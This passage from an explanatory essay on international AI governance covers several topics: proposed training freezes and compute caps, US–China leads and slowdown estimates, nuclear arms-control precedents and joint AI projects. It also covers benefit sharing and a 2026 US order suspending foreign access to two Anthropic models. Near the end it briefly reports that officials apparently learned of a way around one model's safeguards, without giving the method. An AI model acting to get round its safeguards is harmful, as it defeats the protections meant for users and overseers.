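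These limits are low. The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, starts prohibiting models at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the level at which Trager and colleagues would have started licensing them. Developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that level by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose this limit because nobody can predict the scale at which AI becomes dangerous, and because they wanted a margin for better algorithms. People could keep using the existing models. Developers have released the weights of many of them, so a ban on their use would be unenforceable.

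Inspectors would need to know where the chips are to enforce the limits. Within 120 days, each state would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, so a cluster small enough to escape inspection could not practically complete a banned run. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and states outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy them.

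The research restrictions are more unusual. According to MIRI's *Summary*, they would cover training methods that greatly increase general capabilities or reduce the compute a model needs, more efficient AI chips, and ways of spreading a training run across many sites, which could defeat inspections. Officials would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, on the theory that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work. MIRI cites the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produced it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no way to maintain a freeze without it.

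### What remains of a tier

The limits on new training would be the same for the United States, China and Kenya. The leading AI states would be conceding far more than the nuclear-weapon states did in Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because they would accept a date and a numerical limit, and inspectors would check their compliance.

The leaders would still keep several advantages. American companies could go on running their strongest existing models, much as the nuclear-weapon states kept their warheads, and would have most of the chips to run them on. The United States and China would also be the first members of the governing council, each with a veto. An American or Chinese inspector could refuse to let a Brazilian university train a model with 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

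An earlier version of the text, *Article IV*, was less favourable to the two leaders. It left approval to an international body, and a developer could proceed if that body neither responded nor asked for more time within 30 days. The body would also have kept information about lawful runs to itself, whereas under the later version the American and Chinese governments receive it. Scher and colleagues justify the two countries' larger role by arguing that they don't trust each other, so each would want to verify the other's compliance for itself. This distrust is a reason for American inspectors to visit Chinese data centres, but it doesn't explain why the United States should have a veto in a third country such as Brazil.

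Inspectors might also get less access to sensitive sites such as military data centres, an exception that would mostly benefit countries with large armed forces. Scher and colleagues concede that the exception could weaken the agreement if other states thought it unfair.

The permission to keep running existing models looks riskier now than when Scher and colleagues drafted it. In August 2025, they judged that those models could not do much to advance superintelligence without further training. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which reports that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If existing models can do that research, the country with the best models and the most chips could keep advancing during a freeze on training. Scher and colleagues accept that once such models exist, an agreement would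 also have to control how people use them, which would be much more intrusive.

### How better algorithms erode a fixed cap

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continues for *t* years, a training run at a fixed cap *C* will produce a model as capable as one that would need 3<sup>*t*</sup> × *C* today. To hold capability steady, the treaty's parties would have to lower the cap to *C* / 3<sup>*t*</sup>.

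| Years after signing | What a 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP run is worth in today's compute | Cap needed to hold capability steady | Largest uninspected cluster, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 5.3 |
| 2 | 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.6 |

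After three years, the cap would in effect be 27 times looser. A lawful training run could then match the smaller of the roughly 30 models that developers had trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by 2025. Sixteen H100s could match the performance of a model that had once taken 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train in about 27 days instead of two years. To prevent that, inspectors would have to monitor individual chips and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues consider such monitoring morally undesirable even if it were possible.

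The real rate could differ a lot from this average. The same estimate credits the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with roughly two years' worth of progress alone. If research restrictions cut the yearly gain to a factor of 1.5, the cap would loosen by a factor of only 3.4 in three years. The freeze therefore depends heavily on the research restrictions, which are the hardest part of the agreement to verify. The draft lets its technical body lower the thresholds immediately if there is a security risk, but after 30 days the United States and China would both have to approve the change.

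An abstaining state might welcome some of this erosion because it could lawfully build better models each year, but the leading states would see the same trend as a growing threat.

### If only one leader slows

Since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months, according to the research group Epoch AI. If China keeps its current pace and the United States slows to a fraction *r* of that pace, a lead of *L* months disappears after *L* / (1 − *r*) months. The table applies this formula to the average lead and to both ends of the range.

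| American pace | 4-month lead | 7-month lead | 14-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 4 months | 7 months | 14 months |
| Half of China's | 8 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| Three-quarters of China's | 16 months | 28 months | 56 months |

A state with a seven-month lead could thus move at half speed for a little over a year before its rivals caught up. More recent estimates are similar. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), published by the Hoover Institution, puts the lead at six to nine months.

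Assuming that China would keep its pace if the US slowed down probably makes the US lead look more fragile than it is. Chinese companies learn partly by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) points out that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less worth stealing. A developer that relied entirely on copying would never overtake the leader, however slowly the leader moved.

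Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the more important American advantage is computing power, in which the United States leads China by about nine to one. A leading American laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese competitor, which Parrack estimates could make its research 1.9 times as fast. The American laboratory could then slow to about half speed and still roughly keep up. But if American laboratories had enjoyed that advantage since 2023, their lead should by now be far longer than 14 months. Either copying has cancelled out the advantage, or compute has mattered less so far than it will when AI does more of the research, as Parrack expects.

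Even on the favourable assumptions, a slowdown by the United States alone would not give non-frontier states the exchange they need, because it would mainly benefit China, which would owe those states nothing in return.

### What a six-week delay buys

Anthropic has tried a small slowdown by itself. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Amodei, announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large body of data. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage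 quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

If all of Anthropic's progress had stopped for six weeks, the delay would have used up about a fifth of a seven-month lead, but its other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median estimate of only two to three days for the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities, based on a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low, but even a week would be about 3 per cent of the lead.

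Other measures would do more, by the same group's estimates. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop better ones. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. During the wait, researchers could keep working with the previous model, which would be only slightly worse.

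The largest estimated delay is from a limit on compute. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies use no more than 15 per cent of their compute to make AI more capable. A company in their illustration uses 64 per cent for that purpose. The rest would be left for customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year.

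Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, and Larsen and Dean published on the project's site, so these estimates do not independently confirm one another. They also describe a process that nobody has observed. The ranking is more believable than the exact numbers, because postponing one stage of one AI model's development leaves most of a company's research untouched. A treaty that counted postponed training runs as a reciprocal duty would give abstaining states very little.

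A slowdown is also hard to verify. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every pace limit requires companies to report how they use their compute and outside auditors to verify the reports. Otherwise a company could break a waiting period by using chips it had not declared.

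### Is arms control a workable model?

In a June 2026 report, Anthropic said that more time to prepare for AI that improves itself would probably be good, but it gave several reasons to doubt that a coordinated slowdown could work. It said that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, that AI's inputs have many ordinary uses, that anyone who secretly carried on while others paused could take the lead, and that earlier verification systems had taken decades to build.

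In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Goldstein (2026) thinks the company still understated how difficult a slowdown would be. Anthropic's analysis of a slowdown never mentioned China, and Goldstein considers a global pause out of reach without China. Goldstein also expects Beijing to use safety talks mainly to reduce the American lead. A pause would also need the cooperation of the companies that design and make chips. The article gives Goldstein's own views, not the CFR's, and still presents trying to act collectively as better than passivity.

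Scher and colleagues argue fairly convincingly that a training run is easier to hide than the data centre it needs. Sites with more than 100,000 H100s are conspicuous, and intelligence agencies can probably find those with about 10,000, but sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The 16-chip rule would therefore be hard to enforce, and better algorithms would gradually make small clusters more important.

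Their answer is weaker on timing. They cite an estimate that chips able to report securely on their own use would take two to five years to develop, and propose stationing inspectors at data centres until then. Inspections might be quick to start, but two governments that distrust each other would have to admit foreign inspectors almost at once. *Pacing the Frontier* supports Anthropic's report on this point, since its signatories say that the tools for slowing the whole frontier do not yet exist and ask the US government to support an international effort to build them.

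The nuclear record is more encouraging about partial agreements. The negotiators of the 1963 test ban settled for banning the tests they could detect. An early pace limit could likewise cover only the largest data centres, although this would leave a similar loophole for work done in smaller ones.

The incentive to cheat, which Anthropic's report raised, may be the most serious objection, because it would grow as AI became more useful. The MIRI draft provides for sanctions against cheaters and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. Such threats are credible against a small country, but the United States and China would each be threatening a nuclear-armed rival, so the agreement would probably last only as long as both governments feared superintelligence more than falling behind. Amodei rejects a halt for a related reason, arguing that it would be infeasible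 and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

### Who gains from standing still

A freeze would best suit whoever was ahead when it began. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. American companies would keep the best models and most of the compute to run them, and no newcomer could train a rival model. But the companies would lose the profits from the next generation of models, and Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American technological lead.

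China would lose its chance to overtake, but it would no longer have to fear that the United States would reach superintelligence first. A fixed ratio of AI compute might suit China better, depending on the numbers. At today's shares, the 5:3 ratio that Japan accepted in 1922 would require the United States to give up about three-quarters of its compute, or China to more than quadruple its own. The United States would be very unlikely to agree to either. A ratio based on present holdings would be roughly 7:1, and China would have more reason to resent that than Japan had to resent 5:3.

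Under a freeze, non-frontier states would stop falling further behind and would gain some protection from accidents in other countries' laboratories. They would also start closer to the leaders than non-nuclear states did under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Epoch AI, the best models with freely downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A country that joined a freeze now could keep using those models, whereas non-nuclear states had no similar access to warheads.

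It would still need chips to run them at scale, and everyone outside the United States and China has received only about 18 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022. In a separate reply to critics, MIRI suggests giving member states access to the coalition's computing clusters as an incentive to join.

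## What would be the equivalent of disarmament?

Disarmament would require the frontier states to give up some of their existing models and chips, whereas a freeze or a pace limit would let them keep them all. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered something similar when it proposed to hand over its bombs and the plants that made them to international control.

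### The American offer

Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, began work on the proposal that January with a board of consultants. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency, led the board, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was a member. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as published by Atomic Archive, dismissed a simple ban on atomic weapons as unrealistic, even with inspections. The same plants could make material for power stations or for bombs, so inspectors would have had to work out what each government intended. The consultants wanted an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations to own the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants. Any such plant in national hands would then be a violation, whatever its purpose.

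The Authority would spread its plants across many countries. A government could still seize the plants on its own soil. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, the consultants estimated that the government would then need about a year to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat. Other countries would have that year to respond. Lilienthal admitted that the plan was only a warning system.

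The order of steps protected the American lead. The Authority would begin by taking control of raw materials everywhere. The American bombs, the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford and the laboratory at Los Alamos would follow on a schedule that the consultants left to negotiation. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* said that if the plan broke down partway, the plants would still be in the United States. The consultants had added this discussion of stages reluctantly, because they thought it implied distrust of other countries, but Acheson's committee insisted on it. The United States had sent most of its troops home while the Soviet Union kept a large army, so giving up the bomb in one step would have left the Soviet Union militarily superior.

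Transferring knowledge was harder to schedule than transferring plants. The United States would have to explain some theory before negotiations could start, but would release engineering details only as the Authority took over each activity. The consultants were unsure how much the theory would help a rival, and thought it might save a year or so, or no significant time.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch left most mining to private industry and added punishments that no great power could veto. In his speech of 14 June 1946, which Atomic Archive publishes as *The Baruch Plan*, he promised that once controls were working and penalties were in place, bomb-making would stop and existing bombs would be disposed of, but he gave no date for either.

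### Why the Soviet Union refused

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then set up controls. Unlike Baruch's plan, this one set a deadline for disarmament, but at first it offered almost no way to check compliance.

Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", because it would let outsiders interfere in a country's internal affairs. The Soviet Union would accept periodic inspections but no resident inspectors, and it insisted on keeping its veto. It also asked how anyone could be sure that the Americans would destroy their bombs. The suspicion was reasonable, since Truman had written to Baruch in July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm.

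*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the order of steps in the Baruch Plan as a hidden American veto. The United States could have learned where the Soviet uranium was and then abandoned the plan after giving up very little. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

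A fairer schedule would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to make the talks fail. One was that many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years and did not much fear an arms race. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

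*Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, concludes that states resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit. It also calls what they give up in arms control largely symbolic, which does not fit 1946, when both governments regarded the bomb as a real military asset.

### Four ways to give up frontier AI

Deleting a model's weights looks most like scrapping a warhead, but it is much harder to verify. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991. The IAEA could check its account by comparing the uranium its enrichment plant had produced with what was left. Inspectors can't check weights this way, because copying a file takes nothing away from the original. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

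Governments could instead encrypt the weights and divide the key among several states. This would control the encrypted copy but would not show that no other existed. A state could also reverse either step by training the model again, since its engineers would still remember how, and better algorithms would make retraining cheaper every year.

Surrendering computing capacity is easier to verify, because large data centres are hard to hide. The MIRI draft's monitored data centres would be a start, but a real surrender would let an international body decide what the chips may do. It would also have to cover future production, since today's chips will be out of date in a few years. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that if models that were catastrophically dangerous to run already existed, monitoring would have to extend even to small clusters capable of running them.

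The host government could still take its data centres back. In 1946, a government that seized a nuclear plant would have needed a year to build bombs, which gave other countries time to respond, but one that seized a data centre with the weights inside might be using the models the same day. An AI treaty could recover some of that warning time by keeping the weights, or part of the key to them, in another country.

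Merging national projects would be visible, because staff, money and chips would move to a joint laboratory. Other members could not rule out that a country had kept a secret team, although such a team would need chips too. Members could later dissolve the laboratory, but researchers would take home what they had learned from their partners, so the country that had been ahead would permanently lose some of its lead.

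International ownership or licensing is the easiest of the four to check on paper, and perhaps the easiest for a government to accept. The state would also give up the least, because the company's staff, weights and chips would stay where they were and the state could cancel the arrangement by passing a law. Baruch wanted international ownership of the most dangerous plants and licences for most other activities.

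Control over chips would therefore have to come first, as control over uranium did in 1946, because the other three promises are hard to trust without it. Uranium controls would have favoured the United States by exposing Soviet secrets before it gave up anything. Chip controls would favour the other side, since they would at first fall mainly on the leader, the United States, where most of the world's AI chips are.

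### Joint projects for AI

The scheme closest to the Atomic Development Authority is the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. MAGIC would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban such work everywhere else. In a version that Scholefield and colleagues describe, the ban starts at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. They also describe a Joint AI Safety Laboratory that would have a monopoly above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP but could not itself exceed 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. No government took up MAGIC. Adopting it now would mean closing many existing programmes, since dozens of models already exceed the 10<sup>24</sup> threshold.

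Another model is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European states founded in 1954. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Members share the cost of machines that none could easily afford alone, and they keep their national laboratories. A CERN for AI could give smaller countries a serious research centre, but joining it would not require the United States or China to stop any of their own AI work. The duty to publish would also be dangerous if the laboratory built models that could help someone make a weapon.

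Intelsat, which launched the first commercial satellite network in the 1960s, began under American control. Comsat, an American company, managed it and held about 61 per cent, while other countries bought smaller shares. A similar AI project would let the United States keep control at the start while giving its partners a stake. It would cover only what the United States chose to put into it, just as joining Intelsat did not oblige the Americans to give up their military satellites.

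Belfield proposes a project that the United States would run with its allies and with companies. They would agree on a pilot, run it, increase investment if it worked, merge the remaining projects into it, and only then seek agreements with adversaries. A frontier training run in 2030 might need five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment, which Belfield thinks only the richest companies and states could afford. That cost gives allies more reason to join than it gives the United States, since American companies have announced investments on that scale by themselves.

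*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with substantial AI resources, that would not include the United States or China. These countries must now either depend on foreign models, which the supplier could withdraw, or fall behind. They could instead pool their chips, data and researchers. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

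Computing power is the partnership's weak point. Abecassis and colleagues use a count that puts the United States at the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips in October 2025 and the other G7 countries together at 79,000. Five planned European sites would add more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. Abecassis and colleagues accept that the partnership could not match American spending soon and would have to rely on better methods and a narrower focus.

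The members would try to reach the frontier themselves, which is close to the opposite of abstention, although they might also use the project as a bargaining chip.

| Scheme | Who gives up what | When | Who controls the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | All states give up dangerous nuclear plants, and the United States also its bombs | Once controls work, with no date | A UN authority |
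| MAGIC | Members give up advanced AI development of their own | When the ban takes effect | The members jointly |
| CERN model | Members contribute money and staff but keep national projects | On joining | The members jointly |
| Intelsat model | The leader gives up part of its control over a shared system | After an interim period | The leader at first, then a wider group |
| US-led allied project | Companies and allies fold in their separate projects | In the fourth of five phases, with no date | The United States and its allies |
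| Bridge-power partnership | Members pool resources, while the United States and China give up nothing | On joining | The members jointly |

### Would one project hold too much power?

Whoever controlled the only frontier project would have the world's most capable AI and no rival to check them. Making the AI obedient would not solve this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that states and leaders will probably want AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's.

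In the 1940s, the UN commission that debated the Baruch Plan wanted the proposed international atomic authority to hold its plants in trust for the member states. The commission wanted the treaty, rather than the authority, to set the rules for distributing plants and stockpiles among countries. An AI project could likewise spread its data centres across several countries and require keys from more than one government to start a large training run.

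Defenders can also point out that power over AI is already concentrated in a few American companies. Belfield argues that an allied project would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a large company or a single state. He may be right, but his project would also end the competition between those companies and put the American government in the lead. The objection is therefore stronger against his scheme than against a consortium in which rivals share control. It is weakest against the bridge-power partnership, which would add another centre of power.

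### Would merging speed things up?

A joint project would have more chips and researchers than any of its members had alone. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research 1.9 times as fast, which implies that speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. If so, three equal laboratories that merged would advance about 1.7 times as fast as each did before.

Supporters reply that the merged laboratory would no longer have to race its former competitors. It could spend two-thirds of its compute on safety and still move as fast as one of the original three. But a merger doesn't guarantee that choice, and an allied project still worried about China might well use the extra speed. The 2023 proposals address this problem better than Belfield's does, because they ban rival projects. The Joint AI Safety Laboratory also has a fixed ceiling.

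### Why would a leader give up its lead?

A country that is ahead gains little from pooling its work with those behind it, and this problem is worse with AI than it was with nuclear weapons. Once a state has an arsenal that can survive an attack, more bombs add little, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI stops bringing an advantage.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report argued that the American monopoly could not last anyway. It noted that the situation was generally expected to change profoundly within five to twenty years, and argued that international control would only bring the change forward. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb a little over three years later. A state that leads in AI by several months has even more reason to trade its lead while it is still worth something, although it may hope that AI-assisted research will make the lead permanent.

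A leading state might also negotiate because it fears attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that states have sometimes started preventive wars when they expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage. A joint project would remove that motive. The same paper gives reasons to doubt that such a war would happen over AI: many policymakers still treat superintelligence as science fiction, and both leading states have nuclear weapons. These arguments give a leader grounds to negotiate but no reason to surrender anything first.

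### Dates and conditions

None of the AI schemes sets a date by which a frontier state must give up national control. MAGIC comes closest, because states would accept a ban on national projects when they joined. Belfield's phases have no timetable, and he expects his institutions to take years or decades to build. The American pledge of 1946 depended on controls being adequate. That made it more specific than Article VI, which has neither a deadline nor a condition, but in practice the Soviet Union would have had to wait for the United States to decide that the controls were adequate.

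Intelsat shows that a leading state will sometimes accept a deadline for giving up some control. Its 1964 agreement was explicitly temporary and called for a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, with the aim of having them in force a year later. They took effect in 1973, three years late, and management passed from Comsat to Intelsat's own staff over the rest of the decade. But the United States was giving up part of its control over a telephone and television network, which mattered much less to its security than frontier AI does.

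If nobody can predict how long safe controls will take to build, a treaty could let someone other than the leading state judge whether they are ready. The UN commission's final report, in 1948, suggested that the commission itself decide when each stage was complete. But ten of the commission's twelve members had backed the American plan, so the Soviet Union had little reason to trust its judgment.

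## What access to AI would other states be guaranteed?

A frontier state that kept all its models and chips could still promise to let other states use them. The nearest precedent is Article IV of the NPT, in which the parties promised to share peaceful nuclear technology. Parties "in a position to do so" also agreed to help develop it further, especially in non-nuclear-weapon states. The article sets no quantity, price or date, and each supplier decides what it is in a position to share.

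### The record of Article IV

The IAEA's technical cooperation programme trains staff and supplies equipment in about 150 countries. Much of the work concerns cancer treatment, pest control and water supplies, not reactors. Members fund the programme through voluntary contributions, with a target of roughly €90 million a year in the early 2020s, whereas every member must contribute to the regular budget that funds inspections. For decades, developing countries have asked for the programme's funding to be "sufficient, assured and predictable". The programme is also open to states outside the NPT, such as Pakistan, so a state doesn't need to renounce nuclear weapons to benefit.

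Nuclear exporters wrote their own rules on what to sell. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters then began meeting in London, and in 1978 they published common guidelines that called for restraint in selling plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, because such plants can make material for bombs as well as reactor fuel. The group, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, has 48 members, and most parties to the NPT have no vote in it. In 2008 it exempted India from the rule that a buyer must accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities. This let India buy reactors and fuel on the world market without joining the treaty, while other states had given up nuclear weapons to get that access.

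The worst dispute was over enrichment. Iran argued that Article IV gave it a right to enrich uranium, and the United States denied that any such right existed. The article protects the "production" of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes but does not mention enrichment. In 2006, after inspectors found that Iran had hidden nuclear work for years, the UN Security Council ordered it to stop enriching. The 2015 nuclear deal let Iran enrich to a low level without settling the legal question, and the United States left the deal in 2018. Iran had some reason to distrust foreign suppliers. In the 1970s it had bought a share in Eurodif, an enrichment company based in France, but the French and Iranian governments quarreled after the 1979 revolution and Iran never received any fuel.

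The IAEA created a reserve for countries in this position. Its fuel bank in Kazakhstan, which donors funded with $150 million, holds about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to fill one large reactor. A state can buy from the bank if a supplier has cut it off for reasons that are neither technical nor commercial, it can't find fuel elsewhere, and it is in good standing with inspectors. The agency's director general applies these tests, so a state does not have to win a political vote. The bank received its uranium only in 2019, 41 years after the exporters published their guidelines.

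Stauffacher is right that people in the Global South widely think Article IV has delivered less than it promised, but the record is mixed. South Korea bought American, Canadian and French reactors, learned to build its own and now exports them. Suppliers were generally willing to sell reactors, which need fuel and parts for decades, but reluctant to sell the plants that would let a buyer make its own fuel. The right to technology did little for buyers when suppliers judged the technology unsafe to share, and buyers had no one to appeal to.

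### What frontier states could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of benefit sharing: providing the resources used to build AI, giving access to finished models, and sharing the proceeds, which provides money rather than access.

Resources include chips, training data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. A state that had them could build or adapt models for its own languages, crops and diseases. But each resource is of limited use without the others. Dennis and colleagues cite figures showing that only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022, and only 37 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. A state could also use chips to train the models it had promised not to build. Renting out computing power through the cloud is safer,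 since the provider can check what kind of work its customers are doing and cut off their access.

Dennis and colleagues also warn that helping a state narrow the gap with the leaders could encourage it to race them, which it may see no point in doing while it is far behind.

Access to models can come through an ordinary application or through an API, a connection that lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. A hospital could build a diagnostic tool on an API without owning any advanced chips. The hospital could not inspect the model or change it much, and the developer could block dangerous requests. For his US-led allied project, Belfield considers this kind of access and a more generous option, in which the project would transfer the model to a licensed company in each participating state, and that company would sell access locally. He compares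 the second arrangement to a nuclear power plant, which inspectors monitor to make sure nobody diverts the fuel. Inspectors of the AI company would make sure nobody copied the model or retrained it in ways that gave it dangerous abilities.

Anyone can download an open-weight model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that this lets developing regions study and adapt frontier AI that would otherwise be closed to them. It acknowledges that these benefits don't settle whether a developer should release any particular model.

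| What the state receives | What it could build | Risk of spread or misuse | Can the supplier take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in its own data centres | Its own models | It could secretly exceed the treaty's limit | No, but the chips go out of date in a few years |
| Cloud computing | Its own models, within the provider's rules | Lower, because the provider can monitor use | Yes, at once |
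| API access | Applications that call the model | Lower, because the developer can filter requests | Yes, at once |
| A model run by a licensed local company | Applications and supervised adaptations | Someone could steal or copy the weights | Only with the host state's cooperation |
| Open weights | Anything the model can support | Highest, because users can remove the safeguards | No |

The safest forms of AI access to give other states are also the easiest for a supplier to end. Nuclear exporters preferred selling reactors to selling enrichment plants, which likewise left buyers with access that suppliers could easily end.

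### Tying access to safety

Several recent proposals try to combine wider access with limits on dangerous capabilities. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Oxford, links sharing economic gains and transferring technology and skills to the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. It also sets out what developing countries would need before they could use the technology well.

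*Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) presented more specific measures to the hosts of the February 2026 AI summit in India. The measures were suggested at an Oxford workshop in September 2025. India could use its supercomputers to run a public service that gave partner countries computing credits, hosted multilingual models and trained officials. The summit's declaration could commit its signatories to open-weight models and responsible licences. Developers could also pool patents, as drug companies have done for some medicines. India could start much of this without the US government's permission, but none of it would oblige an American company to supply its best model.

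In a paper published by the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace in July 2026, Stauffacher proposes negotiating access to AI and binding rules on extreme risks as a single bargain. He doubts that most states would accept the rules if the leaders appeared to be "pulling up the ladder behind them", and says that access must be "real, funded, and early". He proposes helping countries adapt open models, pooling computing power in regional centres, and using development banks to fund open models as public goods. His example is Apertus, a Swiss model whose makers published its weights, training data and methods.

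Frontier states could accept this fairly easily because they would not have to hand over a frontier model. For the same reason, it may offer too little to a country that has promised never to train one. Such a country would get help using models it could already download, although the money for electricity, chips and training would be new.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes controlled transfers of computing power, algorithms and data to developing countries, and cites the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property as a precedent. That agreement requires rich countries to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries, but it is a discouraging precedent because each rich country chooses which of its programmes to report as meeting the requirement. An AI treaty with the same wording would repeat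 the weakness of Article IV.

Other critics think sharing could make poorer countries more dependent. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) point out that countries which supply genetic material for medical research usually don't receive the resulting products in exchange. They expect the United States and China to use AI, like foreign aid, to win allies. Dennis and colleagues add that a frontier state could restrict a technology that would have spread by itself, then offer to ease the restriction in return for concessions. A treaty's guarantees should therefore be compared with what states could have bought or downloaded without it.

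### How suppliers behaved in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern behind it. It covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not sort its customers by nationality in time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

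Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the technique had found only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company had a commercial interest in saying so, but the government never published its reasons, so no foreign customer could judge who was right. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, and Anthropic's account mentions no exception for Britain or any other ally.

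The government began easing the order on 26 June, when it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 companies and some government agencies, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026). South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) describes the companies as "trusted" American firms. The government then lifted the remaining controls, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. For about 19 days, foreign customers had no access and no procedure for regaining it.

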